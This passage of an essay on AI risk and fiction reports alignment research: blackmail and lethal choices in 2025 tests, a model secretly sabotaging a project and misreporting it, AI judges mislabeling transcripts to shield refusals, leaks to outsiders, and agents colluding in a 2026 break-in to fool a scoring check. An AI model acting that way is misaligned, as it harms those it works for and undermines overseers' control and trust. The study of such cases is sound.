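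Turner and colleagues prove the general result by a similar swap. Whenever a reward function makes shutdown the best place to end up, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of another lasting state produces a function that favors the other state. So the functions that favor shutdown can't outnumber the rest, and where there are many ways to stay on, they form a small minority. The proof relies on there being many ways to stay on and only one way to be off, and doesn't assume a survival instinct. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying, including functions unrelated to the game's usual score.

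The paper similarly defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A state's power is roughly the average, over many reward functions, of the best result the agent could reach from there. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state with a choice of two permanent destinations has a power of 2/3, since the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3.

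### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues caution that their theorem does not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. It concerns optimal policies in a finite world that the agent can observe completely. In real tasks, agents can rarely observe everything, and training rarely finds the optimal policy.

Another difficulty is that the theorem gives equal weight to every way of assigning the same rewards, while developers, as the paper acknowledges, try to choose a good reward function. A good one might be an exception to what the theorem shows for most reward functions. This weakens the inference that the result probably holds for the one developers choose, although it doesn't establish that they can reliably find the exceptions.

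In CoinRun, the reward was for collecting coins. An optimal policy would have collected them wherever they were, but the trained policy ran past them. This suggests what may be the most serious gap in applying a theorem about a reward function to a trained system. The theorem describes the policy that scores best, while the trained system may have learned a different goal or no stable goal at all. Its goal might give it more or less reason to resist shutdown than the reward does.

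Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Because trained agents need not come close to maximizing reward, they examine whether changing an agent's target can redirect its decision-making. If it can, the counting argument also applies to many imperfect agents. This brings the theory closer to real systems, but it is harder to apply to language models, which learn most of what they know in pretraining, before anyone rewards them for completing tasks. Only tests can show how a particular model behaves when someone is about to replace it.

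### The blackmail tests of 2025

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran such tests on 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Nolan (2025) reported the results for Fortune in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. In the best-known scenario, a model worked as an agent at a fictional company and had access to its e-mail. From the messages, the model could learn that an executive was about to have it replaced and was having an affair. The researchers designed the scenario so that the model's only realistic options were to accept the replacement or use the affair against him.

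Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed the threats to both the model and its goal, all but one of the models behaved harmlessly. In a more extreme version, the executive was in mortal danger and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would save him. Most of the models canceled it, causing his death, when they faced both replacement and a conflict with their assigned goal. Anthropic called this setup extremely contrived.

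Some of the models' written reasoning closely follows the argument about instrumental goals. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which a model with the goal of serving American interests wrote that decommissioning would end its ability to do so, and that it therefore had to act. Researchers had given it that goal, but nobody had told it to protect itself. Still, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action, and a model trained on many arguments about self-preservation can repeat one.

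Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, but concluded that it arose mainly because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. When the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on expectations from pretraining, which they think came partly from science fiction.

Showing the model the right behavior wasn't enough to close the gap. The researchers trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation. Its average rate of misbehavior across three tests, including the blackmail scenario, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. One possible explanation is that, as in CoinRun, the examples without reasoning were consistent with many lessons, and the reasoning ruled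 some of them out. The experiments don't establish this.

Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, that score is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere, because Anthropic had trained them on scenarios built to resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that didn't have that training.

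### Four case studies from summer 2026

By 2026 the original blackmail scenario was less informative, and researchers looked for other failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with 14 models from six developers. In most of the scenarios, an AI "auditor" played the people and supplied the documents, and each model ran each one 20 times. A second AI model sorted the results.

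In the most alarming case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged a fictional project on which it was acting as a research agent. The project was meant to remove certain capacities from an AI model, including some connected with reporting on itself. The agent had already objected on the record, and the project's leader had told it that the decision was final. It secretly made the procedure ineffective, then reported that everything had gone normally and succeeded. It admitted this only when the leader asked directly whether anything was missing from the report. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one run, and the other ten models tested did nothing covert in 200 runs. Many of those ten interfered openly, by pausing the work and telling the team.

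In the second scenario, the founder of a failing company used an agent to mislead his investors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent notices with a figure the company's lawyer hadn't approved, drafted a reply that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, and removed that payment from a spreadsheet at his request. It refused only when he wanted to rewrite the board's minutes. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none.

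The models mostly failed by obeying a dishonest person, and they pursued no aim of their own. But in some runs GPT-5.5 recognized the fraud, passed private information to the lawyer, and warned investors after the founder had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues count that as a failure too. An agent that has misread the evidence could do irreversible harm this way, and GPT-5.5 could have declined to continue instead.

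The third study is the closest to a controlled experiment. Developers increasingly use AI models as judges to label the behavior of other models, and these labels may be used in training. In the study, judges read 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because it would have supported mass surveillance. They had to label only whether the model had followed the instruction, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the judges were told that this label would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 74.4%. With the same transcripts but the opposite stated consequence, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%.

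Confusion about the question explains some of the errors, since a stricter definition of "non-compliant" lowered Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%. But confusion alone doesn't explain why the errors depend on the consequence. Even with an explicit option to decline, Sonnet 4.6 returned the wrong label in 26.7% of cases. Anthropic wants its models to object to mass surveillance, but it doesn't want them to falsify records to protect such objections, and nobody chose that extension of the goal. Judges from other developers made far fewer errors (11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). The comparison isn't a fair ranking, though, because the transcripts concerned values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

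In the last scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic that was about to publish a misleading safety result. It raised the problem with its superiors, as it should have, and they told it to drop the matter. After the system blocked its e-mail to outside auditors, Claude gave a hesitant junior employee evidence and helped her word a message to researchers at other companies. It also warned her about the risk to her job and told her she didn't have to act. Across the simulations, the models rarely leaked information themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three of 20 runs, and every other model did so at most once. The researchers had no reliable automatic way to count the subtler coaching, so they give no rate for it.

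### The objection that the tests are contrived

Anthropic's 2025 report acknowledges part of this objection: its scenarios forced a choice between failure and harm, while real work usually offers other options. The 96% figure is how often one model chose blackmail after researchers had supplied a motive and the means and closed off the alternatives. The Next Web points out that it is not a real-world rate. Lynch and colleagues also kept revising their scenarios until some model failed, and then counted how often models failed in them. A model may therefore score low only because nobody adapted the scenario to it.

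A deeper version of the objection is that the scenarios invite role-play. Language models continue text, and an e-mail archive with a secret affair and an approaching shutdown reads like the opening of a thriller. Kutasov and colleagues largely agree, and think Claude treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a related scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. The sabotage study is open to the same complaint, since Gemini found objections already on file under its own name and may have been continuing a story the researchers had begun.

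The Next Web replies that it makes no difference to the executive whether the threat comes from a real wish to survive or from a statistical pattern that imitates one. This is right about harm, since an agent with access to e-mail can send a threat while playing a part, but it doesn't answer how often this would happen. If role-play is the cause, the behavior should depend heavily on how much a situation resembles a story, and most office work doesn't resemble one very much. The judging experiment is harder to dismiss as role-play, because its task is dull classification and the errors still vary with the consequences.

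Artificial tests can also make models look safer than they are, since a model may behave well because it recognizes the test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses to represent being tested, its rate of blackmail in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7%. The pattern was less clear in the sabotage study. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the work in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight.

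Events outside simulations offer some evidence, but they don't show how often such behavior occurs. Lynch and colleagues cite an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during what was supposed to be an isolated test. For better estimates, Lynch and colleagues want all developers to share a fixed set of realistic scenarios that nobody has tuned to a particular model.

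## Where the films match real systems and where they mislead

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, is the best real case to compare with the films, because OpenAI let outsiders examine what its agents had written during the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. When they write that an agent believed or wanted something, they base this on its written reasoning. Their report and OpenAI's own technical report were both published on August 26.

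### A break-in during a test

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to reach a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the test's makers couldn't always tell whether a flaw was usable. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model. In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on the test. The agents were supposed to be cut off from one another and from the internet, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

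The agents shared a service for installing software. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave notes there and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had joined. Most were copies of one research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale to the public.

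The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second check would review their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they began looking for ways to fool it. Some tried to find records of earlier test runs at Hugging Face, with clues about the scoring. After one agent found working login details exposed online, others started to break in, and about 700 eventually took part. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

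As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never put the second check in place, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

### Seven points of comparison

| Question | Usual film answer | Learned systems | Closest film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the goal come from? | The program's own decision, or a careless order | Training, and whatever earns reward | *WarGames* |
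| Is there an awakening? | Yes, at a particular moment | No, behavior changes gradually | *Tron* (1982) |
| One mind or many copies? | One program with one will | Often many copies of one model | *Her* |
| Is consciousness needed? | Yes, in order to rebel | No | *Colossus* |
| Does behavior reveal the motive? | Yes, and the program often explains it | Often not | *Ex Machina* |
| Why resist shutdown? | To go on living | To finish a task, if it resists at all | *Tron: Ares* (Athena) |
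| What stops it? | A hero who reaches its core | Ordinary controls, if people use them | *Tron: Legacy* |

*WarGames* comes closest to real systems in where the program's goal comes from, because what the WOPR learns depends on how its simulations score a war. The agents were also pursuing a score, and training had made them more willing to cheat for it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and earned the reward, which made similar cheating more likely. None of the films discussed so far shows people unknowingly rewarding a program for a trick, or a program learning the wrong goal from a correct reward, as the CoinRun agent did. Unlike the agents, the WOPR also can't tell a game from reality. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

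The Master Control Program in the first *Tron* becomes dangerous gradually, with no scene in which it wakes up, and the trouble with OpenAI's agents also developed gradually. OpenAI traces it to May 8, when an agent in training couldn't open the links that a spreadsheet task required, tried to get around the block on internet access, and happened to leave a file in a shared service. On May 12 another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and the next day other agents came across such notes. Unlike these agents, the Master Control Program is a single program that keeps everything it gains. OpenAI erased the agents' messages on July 6, but by July 8 new agents had built another message board, presumably because training had left the habit in the model itself.

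Rogue programs in films usually have a single will. In *Her*, however, many operating systems find one another, work together and leave together, which is closer to what happened in July. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one agent wrote on finding the others. The agents' clipped messages, which the investigators struggled to interpret, also recall the private language of Colossus and Guardian. Unlike Skynet, though, the agents did not act as a single mind. They set off false alarms and apologized for them. One accidentally impersonated another, and one announced a risky plan and then allowed about 40 seconds for objections.

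Colossus takes over because it has an order and controls the missiles, and whether it feels anything makes no difference to the plot. Similarly, impossible tasks, long running times and past rewards for cheating explain much of what the agents did, whether or not they experienced anything. Their exclamations are weak evidence of feeling, since a model trained on human writing will have learned how excited people write.

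### Motives, shutdown and the people in charge

In *Ex Machina*, Caleb watches Ava closely and still misjudges why she is kind to him. Outsiders also misjudged the agents. The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) claim in late July that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. Many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Fortune's guess was reasonable from the outside, because a Hugging Face employee had described the intruder as fairly cautious and not trying to break anything.

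The agents' motive isn't fully clear from the transcripts either. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, and roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI, by contrast, describes agents that were trying to find the solutions. Wijk and colleagues' account seems more plausible, since many agents were already convinced that their tasks had no solution to steal. But the motives overlap, and the investigators had no time to check the classification carefully. It was done by copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them.

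The agents resembled film AIs least in their attitude to their own survival. In the 2025 blackmail tests, some models had gone to great lengths to avoid being replaced. In July 2026, several agents risked or gave up their own runs so that others could learn about the scoring. One agent told another to go ahead with an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath". Many of the volunteers believed they had already ruined their own chances of passing, so continuing was of little use to them. This fits the argument that survival is an instrumental goal, but it doesn't explain why agents would make sacrifices for "peers" with different tasks. OpenAI suspects that they learned to cooperate from training with an official teamwork tool, then carried the habit into situations where it wasn't appropriate.

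Athena in *Tron: Ares* is the film character most like these agents, since she fights a shutdown to carry out her directive but accepts being printed again and again. The resemblance is limited because ending one run while thousands of copies continue is a much smaller loss than ending the model. The agents' willingness to stop for one another also doesn't show that they would have stopped for a person.

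*Tron: Legacy* is the closest of the films to reality on how such a system can be stopped, because Clu would be easy to delete if anybody outside the Grid knew about him. OpenAI could have ended the test at any time, and some of its staff had seen signs of trouble. On June 27, an alarm led them to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the shared service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't have to stop. The agents' activity then caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI paused its cybersecurity tests, made repairs and resumed on July 7, before the responsible managers understood that agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

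The incident also ended without anyone defeating the agents in a final battle. Early on July 12, a large share of them stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of those reported that they had lost access or waited for it to return, while others turned to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in only on July 20, and then shut the test down. It now estimates that its newer monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In early experiments, it also found that a model was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when given the instructions and software used in its commercial products. Both figures are the company's own and were produced after the event, but the second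 suggests that better instructions can help a lot.

A short summary of the incident sounds like a film plot: programs in a sealed laboratory discover one another, set up a secret channel, sacrifice themselves for the group and attack a company. A film would probably leave out the rest. Hundreds of agents broke into the company to get past a check that didn't exist. They showed no hatred of people and had no plan to rule them. One agent even vetoed a proposal to e-mail a real researcher through a hijacked system, because that would be manipulating a person. The intrusion still wasn't harmless. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, calls it a major warning shot and adds that it might be the last.

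### Why a story is poor evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, found that more than half the time he raised the subject, people responded by bringing up the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) explains why he refuses to start the discussion from such fiction. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, he introduced that term in a 2003 talk.

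His main objection is that a story has no probabilities in it. A forecaster can write that a war is 10% likely, or admit to having no idea, but a novelist has to decide what happens, down to the color of a character's earrings. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. Details that make a scene easier to picture also make it less likely to come true. If a plot depends on six developments, and each has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole plot has a chance of 0.6^6, or about 5%.

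A film's title then makes all those details sound like one idea. Somebody who asks whether AI will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one future out of a vast number. Yudkowsky measures this in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If there are 2^100 possible futures, 98 bits narrow them down to a short list of four, and two more identify the right one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to get a possibility onto the short list, but a film puts one there without that evidence, for reasons unrelated to how likely it is.

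Films also shape what people argue about. *The Matrix* suggests a war between two sides, so people ask who would win rather than how differently an AI might be built or how much depends on its starting conditions. Yudkowsky thinks viewers treat a film as something that once happened somewhere else, not as a prophecy, and notes that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on the date of Skynet's attack. When they hear about a plan to build a very intelligent machine, they object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He admits that he made the same mistake when he once defended a character in a novel by pointing out that the man had lost most of his hardware. These observations come from his own conversations, so they don't establish how many people reason this way.

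The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a more specific distortion in 2002, which he called good-story bias. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Bostrom asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with no successors. He argues that this may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. A popular film needs a contest, usually one that people can win. The machine therefore has to give some warning, attack at a pace that humans can match and have a weak spot, such as the gap in the Master Control Program's shield or VIKI's core.

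This probably explains two of the mismatches in the table. A single program with a core can be defeated in the last scene more easily than a thousand copies on rented computers. A villain who announces its motive is also easier for an audience to follow than one whose motive has to be worked out from 1,300 transcripts. There are exceptions, such as *Colossus*, in which the machine wins. The bias leads film-makers to leave out futures that would make dull films, such as sudden extinction, but it doesn't show how likely those futures are.

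### Refuting the film instead of the argument

The same mistake can lead people to dismiss a danger. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers from a London think tank, Eden (2016) complains that critics of AI-risk arguments often attack the plots of films. He points out that most researchers who write about the dangers of superintelligent AI explicitly reject the idea of a robot uprising. He cites articles in the Guardian and Ars Technica in which critics attributed film plots to writers who had carefully distanced themselves from those plots.

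In Eden's account, those researchers fear indifference. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave the species, and motorway builders don't hate the ants whose nest they destroy. A machine that was much more intelligent than people and had a badly chosen goal might treat people similarly. Proving that software can't feel hatred would refute *The Terminator* but not this argument. In the earlier arithmetic, ruling out a plot with a 5% chance still leaves the other 95%, which may include many other ways for things to go wrong.

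Eden has an interest in the matter, since he co-edited a book on the subject and wants people to take the debate seriously. He doesn't count how often critics make this mistake, and two articles don't show that it is common. The logical point still holds. In July 2026, AI agents attacked a company even though, as far as anyone can tell, they had no grudges or lust for power, so the absence of those motives doesn't rule out an attack.

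Some of those agents raised ethical objections and then overrode them, while a few held back, so "indifference" doesn't quite describe them either. Eden was writing before there were language models trained on a great deal of writing about human morality, and such a model can evidently recognize a wrong and commit it anyway.

### Stories as thought experiments

Eden thinks some science fiction has contributed greatly to the understanding of AI and its risks, and he finds the machines of *2001* and *Ex Machina* subtler and more rational than the Terminators. He prefers the old tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, which he thinks shows how easily careless people can set powerful forces to work and lose control of them.

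This defense works best if a story is read as a thought experiment about what would follow from a premise. Readers can then check the reasoning without believing the premise or relying on the characters. Clarke's explanation of HAL passes this test, because the conflict between HAL's orders would lead to the same result without the spaceship or the red eye. The order in *Colossus* passes too. Skynet's story fails at the awakening, because the film gives no reasoning for it.

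A thought experiment of this kind can show that something is possible. One sound counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a well-meant order can't do harm. But it can't show how often the harm would occur, and an author can always choose the outcome. The WOPR learns the right lesson from tic-tac-toe, and Ares turns out to be kind, because the screenwriters wrote them that way. Yudkowsky's worry about the short list also still applies, because a person who gets every example from films will think only of dangers that somebody found worth filming. His most serious charge against borrowed stories is that they stop people from using their own imaginations.

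HAL's puzzle fits the agents surprisingly well. They were told to capture the flag using only the intended flaw, which no honest attempt could do in an impossible task. HAL gets out of its conflict by removing the people its orders apply to, while the agents tried to make it look as if they had followed their instructions. A test designer who had Clarke's story in mind might have thought to look for impossible tasks. That would have been well worth doing, because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. But the designer could not have learned from the story that the agents would find one another, or how much more readily they would cheat after months of training. OpenAI learned that from its own training records, which it searched after the break-in.

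## Experiments on how films change viewers' opinions

Yudkowsky judged the influence of films from his own conversations. Researchers can test it more strictly by deciding at random who sees a film and then asking everyone the same questions. Because the groups start out similar on average, a clear difference in their answers is probably due to the film. Researchers can also randomly vary a picture, a phrase or the order of questions in a survey to test its effect. Only a few such experiments involve fictional robots or AI, and some of the most useful evidence comes from experiments using *The Hunger Games*, a story about a cruel government.

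### Three routes from a story to a belief

**Cultivation** is the theory that long exposure to a medium's recurring stories shifts beliefs about the world. If it is right, one film makes little difference, but people who have watched hundreds should see the world a little more as films show it than light viewers do. The theory also depends on the stories agreeing, and those about AI may not, since the AI is a villain in only about half of the films that feature one.

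**Narrative transportation** is absorption in a story, which many psychologists think makes the story's claims more persuasive. A viewer caught up in a plot is less inclined to argue with it. On this account, a single film can change an opinion, the most absorbed viewers should change most, and the change may last. Its direction should depend on the film, so a likable robot should make people warmer toward robots. Science fiction may be less persuasive than other genres, though. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes earlier work in which readers used information from a fantastic story to answer questions about the real world, but less than they did with a more ordinary story. Perhaps a strange setting makes it easier to keep the story separate from the real world.

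**Priming** means bringing an idea to mind just before a question, without having to teach people anything, to see whether it changes their answer. A photograph of the Terminator above a news article might make readers more hostile to military robots for a few minutes, but it shouldn't affect anyone who doesn't recognize the picture.

Researchers can test priming in five minutes and transportation in an evening. Cultivation is harder to test because it takes years, and they can't randomly assign people to watch different films over a lifetime.

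### "Killer robots" as a phrase and as a memory

Ed Finn wrote in the New York Times that stories about killer robots are a dangerous way to think about AI because they influence decisions about how such systems should work. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter had just tested a version of this claim. They chose autonomous weapons, which select their own targets, because opponents call these weapons "killer robots" and supporters accuse the opponents of using films to frighten the public.

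Carpenter had already run a simpler test in 2013, which she describes on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog. The polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about letting machines decide whom to attack. Half of them read a question in dry military language about weapons, and the other half read about "lethal robots". A second question used either "autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference to the answers, and the variation was within the margin of error. Nearly 40% of Americans strongly opposed the weapons.

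With 500 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between groups is roughly six percentage points. The test therefore rules out a large effect of the phrase "killer robots" but could easily have missed a small one.

Young and Carpenter's later experiment, published in 2018, added questions about films. They summarize it for Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a number of hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so the first half had science fiction freshly in mind. The researchers also compared the label "killer robots" with a neutral one. Neither the label nor answering the film questions first had a significant effect on the sample as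 a whole.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and still more opposed if the film questions came first. The question order had this effect only among the keenest fans. Young and Carpenter call the effect in this group strong, but they don't quantify it in their summary.

The finding about heavy viewers is a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment. Young and Carpenter randomly assigned which label each person read and when the film questions came, but they couldn't assign how many films a person had watched over the previous thirty years. People who already distrust machines may seek out films about dangerous ones, or an interest in technology may lead people both to watch science fiction and to read about the faults of real weapons. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age or education, but not for unmeasured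 ones.

The reminder's effect on fans is better evidence of a cause, because the reminder was randomly assigned. But the keenest fans are a small group. If they made up a tenth of the sample, the comparison would depend on about 50 people in each half, and a few unusual answers could change the result. The effect also doesn't show where the fans' opposition came from, because a reminder can strengthen an opinion that somebody holds for different reasons.

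The pattern is roughly what priming would predict, except that the reminder didn't change most people's opinions, even though most have heard of the Terminator and so should have had something to remember. Young and Carpenter conclude that only deep immersion in science fiction makes a difference, not a superficial acquaintance with killer robots.

Researchers who ran one survey think the public dislikes autonomous weapons because of what the weapons would do. When respondents explained their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction, while many gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons. These answers are modest evidence, since people don't always know what has influenced them. They fit the results of a separate survey experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, in which Americans' opinions of autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether they believed the weapons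 made more errors than human-operated ones. Beliefs about how well a weapon works seem to matter more than a frightening name for it.

### A full-length film about a robot

Appel and colleagues assigned people to films, which Young and Carpenter could not do. About half of their 56 participants, mostly students around 21 years old, watched *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an aging jewel thief with failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. The rest watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. Both are science fiction films of almost the same length, and they had the same IMDb rating, but the second has nothing to do with robots. None of the participants had seen or heard of either film.

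Afterwards everyone answered questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, about humanlike robots that care for old people. Those who had watched *Robot & Frank* rated their understanding of such robots a full point higher than the others did. The gap was still 0.97 points a little over two weeks later, which is longer than priming alone is likely to last.

Willingness to use such a robot is another matter. The *Robot & Frank* group scored only 0.16 points higher, which is well within what chance would produce, and 0.12 points higher after two weeks. Yet the paper's abstract links the film to greater willingness. It does so through an indirect path with three steps:

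1. Watching the film raised understanding by 1.00 point.
2. For each extra point of understanding, participants scored 0.38 points higher on whether such robots fitted their own values and lives.
3. For each extra point on that measure, they were 0.79 points more willing to use one.

Multiplying the three steps (1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79) gives about 0.30 points of extra willingness, which is statistically significant. But only the first step is experimental. The other two are correlations between answers that the same people gave in the same session, and someone who already wanted a robot might well say that it fitted their values.

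If this path raised willingness by 0.30 points but the groups differed by only 0.16, something else must have lowered it. Appel and colleagues suggest that some people who understand a new technology better may like it less. They also point out that their experiment may have been too small to detect an overall effect. The margin of error was about half a point either way, so the film could have made people noticeably keener on robots or slightly less keen.

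Even the gain in understanding is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the statements used to measure it was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people." That should be easier for anyone who has just watched a 90-minute film about a robot supporting an elderly man. The experiment establishes that viewers remember what a fictional robot does and apply it to real ones. They could pick up a false idea of what robots can do in the same way.

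The results give little support to transportation as the explanation. Participants found the two films about equally absorbing (5.18 and 5.21 out of 7 on average), but viewers who were more absorbed in *Robot & Frank* didn't respond to it more strongly. The group was so small that only a large difference would have been visible.

*Robot & Frank* is also a friendly film. Appel and colleagues think a story in which technology punishes human arrogance might have a more negative effect, but they didn't test one.

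### *The Hunger Games* and political violence

The best evidence on dark stories from experiments with a proper comparison group is about governments. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, with 971 participants in total. In *The Hunger Games*, a dictatorship forces children to fight to the death on television until a girl named Katniss inspires a rebellion. Participants read about 1,700 words from the beginning of the novel and watched nearly 18 minutes of scenes from the films. They then rated several kinds of protest against an unjust government on a slider from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable". A control group answered the questions without seeing anything first.

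The table gives the average positions on the 0-to-100 slider, from Jones and Paris's online appendix. The first number in each pair is for people who saw the fiction and the second is for the control group.

| Experiment | Fiction shown | Violent protest | Armed rebellion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, adults | *The Hunger Games* | 20 and 12 | 22 and 13 |
| First, adults | *Divergent* | 18 and 12 | 24 and 13 |
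| Second, students | *The Hunger Games* | 31 and 24 | 31 and 22 |
| Third, students | *The Hunger Games* | 30 and 25 | 29 and 24 |

*Divergent* is another series about a young woman in an oppressive society. In every comparison, people who had seen the fiction were more willing to justify violence, but no more willing to justify peaceful civil disobedience, which most people already accepted.

*How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism*, Jones and Paris's article for a general audience in The Critical Flame, describes people in the first experiment as 8 percentage points "more likely" to call radical acts justifiable. This refers to a shift in the average position of the slider, which stayed far closer to "never" than to "always". The wording is easy to misread as meaning that eight more people in a hundred came to approve of armed rebellion.

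The differences in the third experiment are also not statistically significant, even though Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which require less evidence for a result in the predicted direction. The effect of *The Hunger Games* on both violent items is much clearer when all three experiments are combined.

Jones and Paris used the second and third experiments to look for the cause. To test whether violent scenes simply excite people and make violence seem more acceptable, they showed one group in the second experiment equally violent clips from the *Fast and Furious* films, which had no such effect. In the third, one group read and watched news about real protesters in Thailand facing tear gas and water cannons. This group was no more willing to justify violence than the control group, and scored about 7 points lower than the *Hunger Games* group. Jones and Paris suggest that people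 may draw political lessons more readily from an imaginary world than from factual reporting.

A simpler possibility is that *The Hunger Games* engaged participants more than the Thai news did. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated it 45 for inspiration and the news 18, and they also found it more exciting and more interesting. The *Fast and Furious* clips were about as exciting as those from *The Hunger Games* but much less interesting. A gripping documentary about Thailand might therefore have worked as well as the novel. This would favor transportation over anything peculiar to fiction, although Jones and Paris didn't test it.

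In these experiments, watching *The Hunger Games* did not measurably lower trust in politicians, although many people expect dystopian stories to make audiences cynical. Trust averaged 39 out of 100 among people who had seen the film and 37 in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Support for open political debate rose slightly. Viewers seem to have accepted the heroine's view that rebellion can be right without concluding that their own leaders resembled her enemies.

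If people respond to films about AI in the same way, *The Terminator* might change their views on how it is acceptable to treat a dangerous machine more than their views on how dangerous real machines are. This is only an analogy, because none of the three experiments included questions about machines.

### Pictures of Skynet and Ultron

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) asked 1,936 American adults directly about AI in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", and others read both statements or neither. Participants also saw either no picture or one of three sets: Amazon's Alexa speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri; two real personal robots; or the Terminator, the Skynet logo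 and Ultron.
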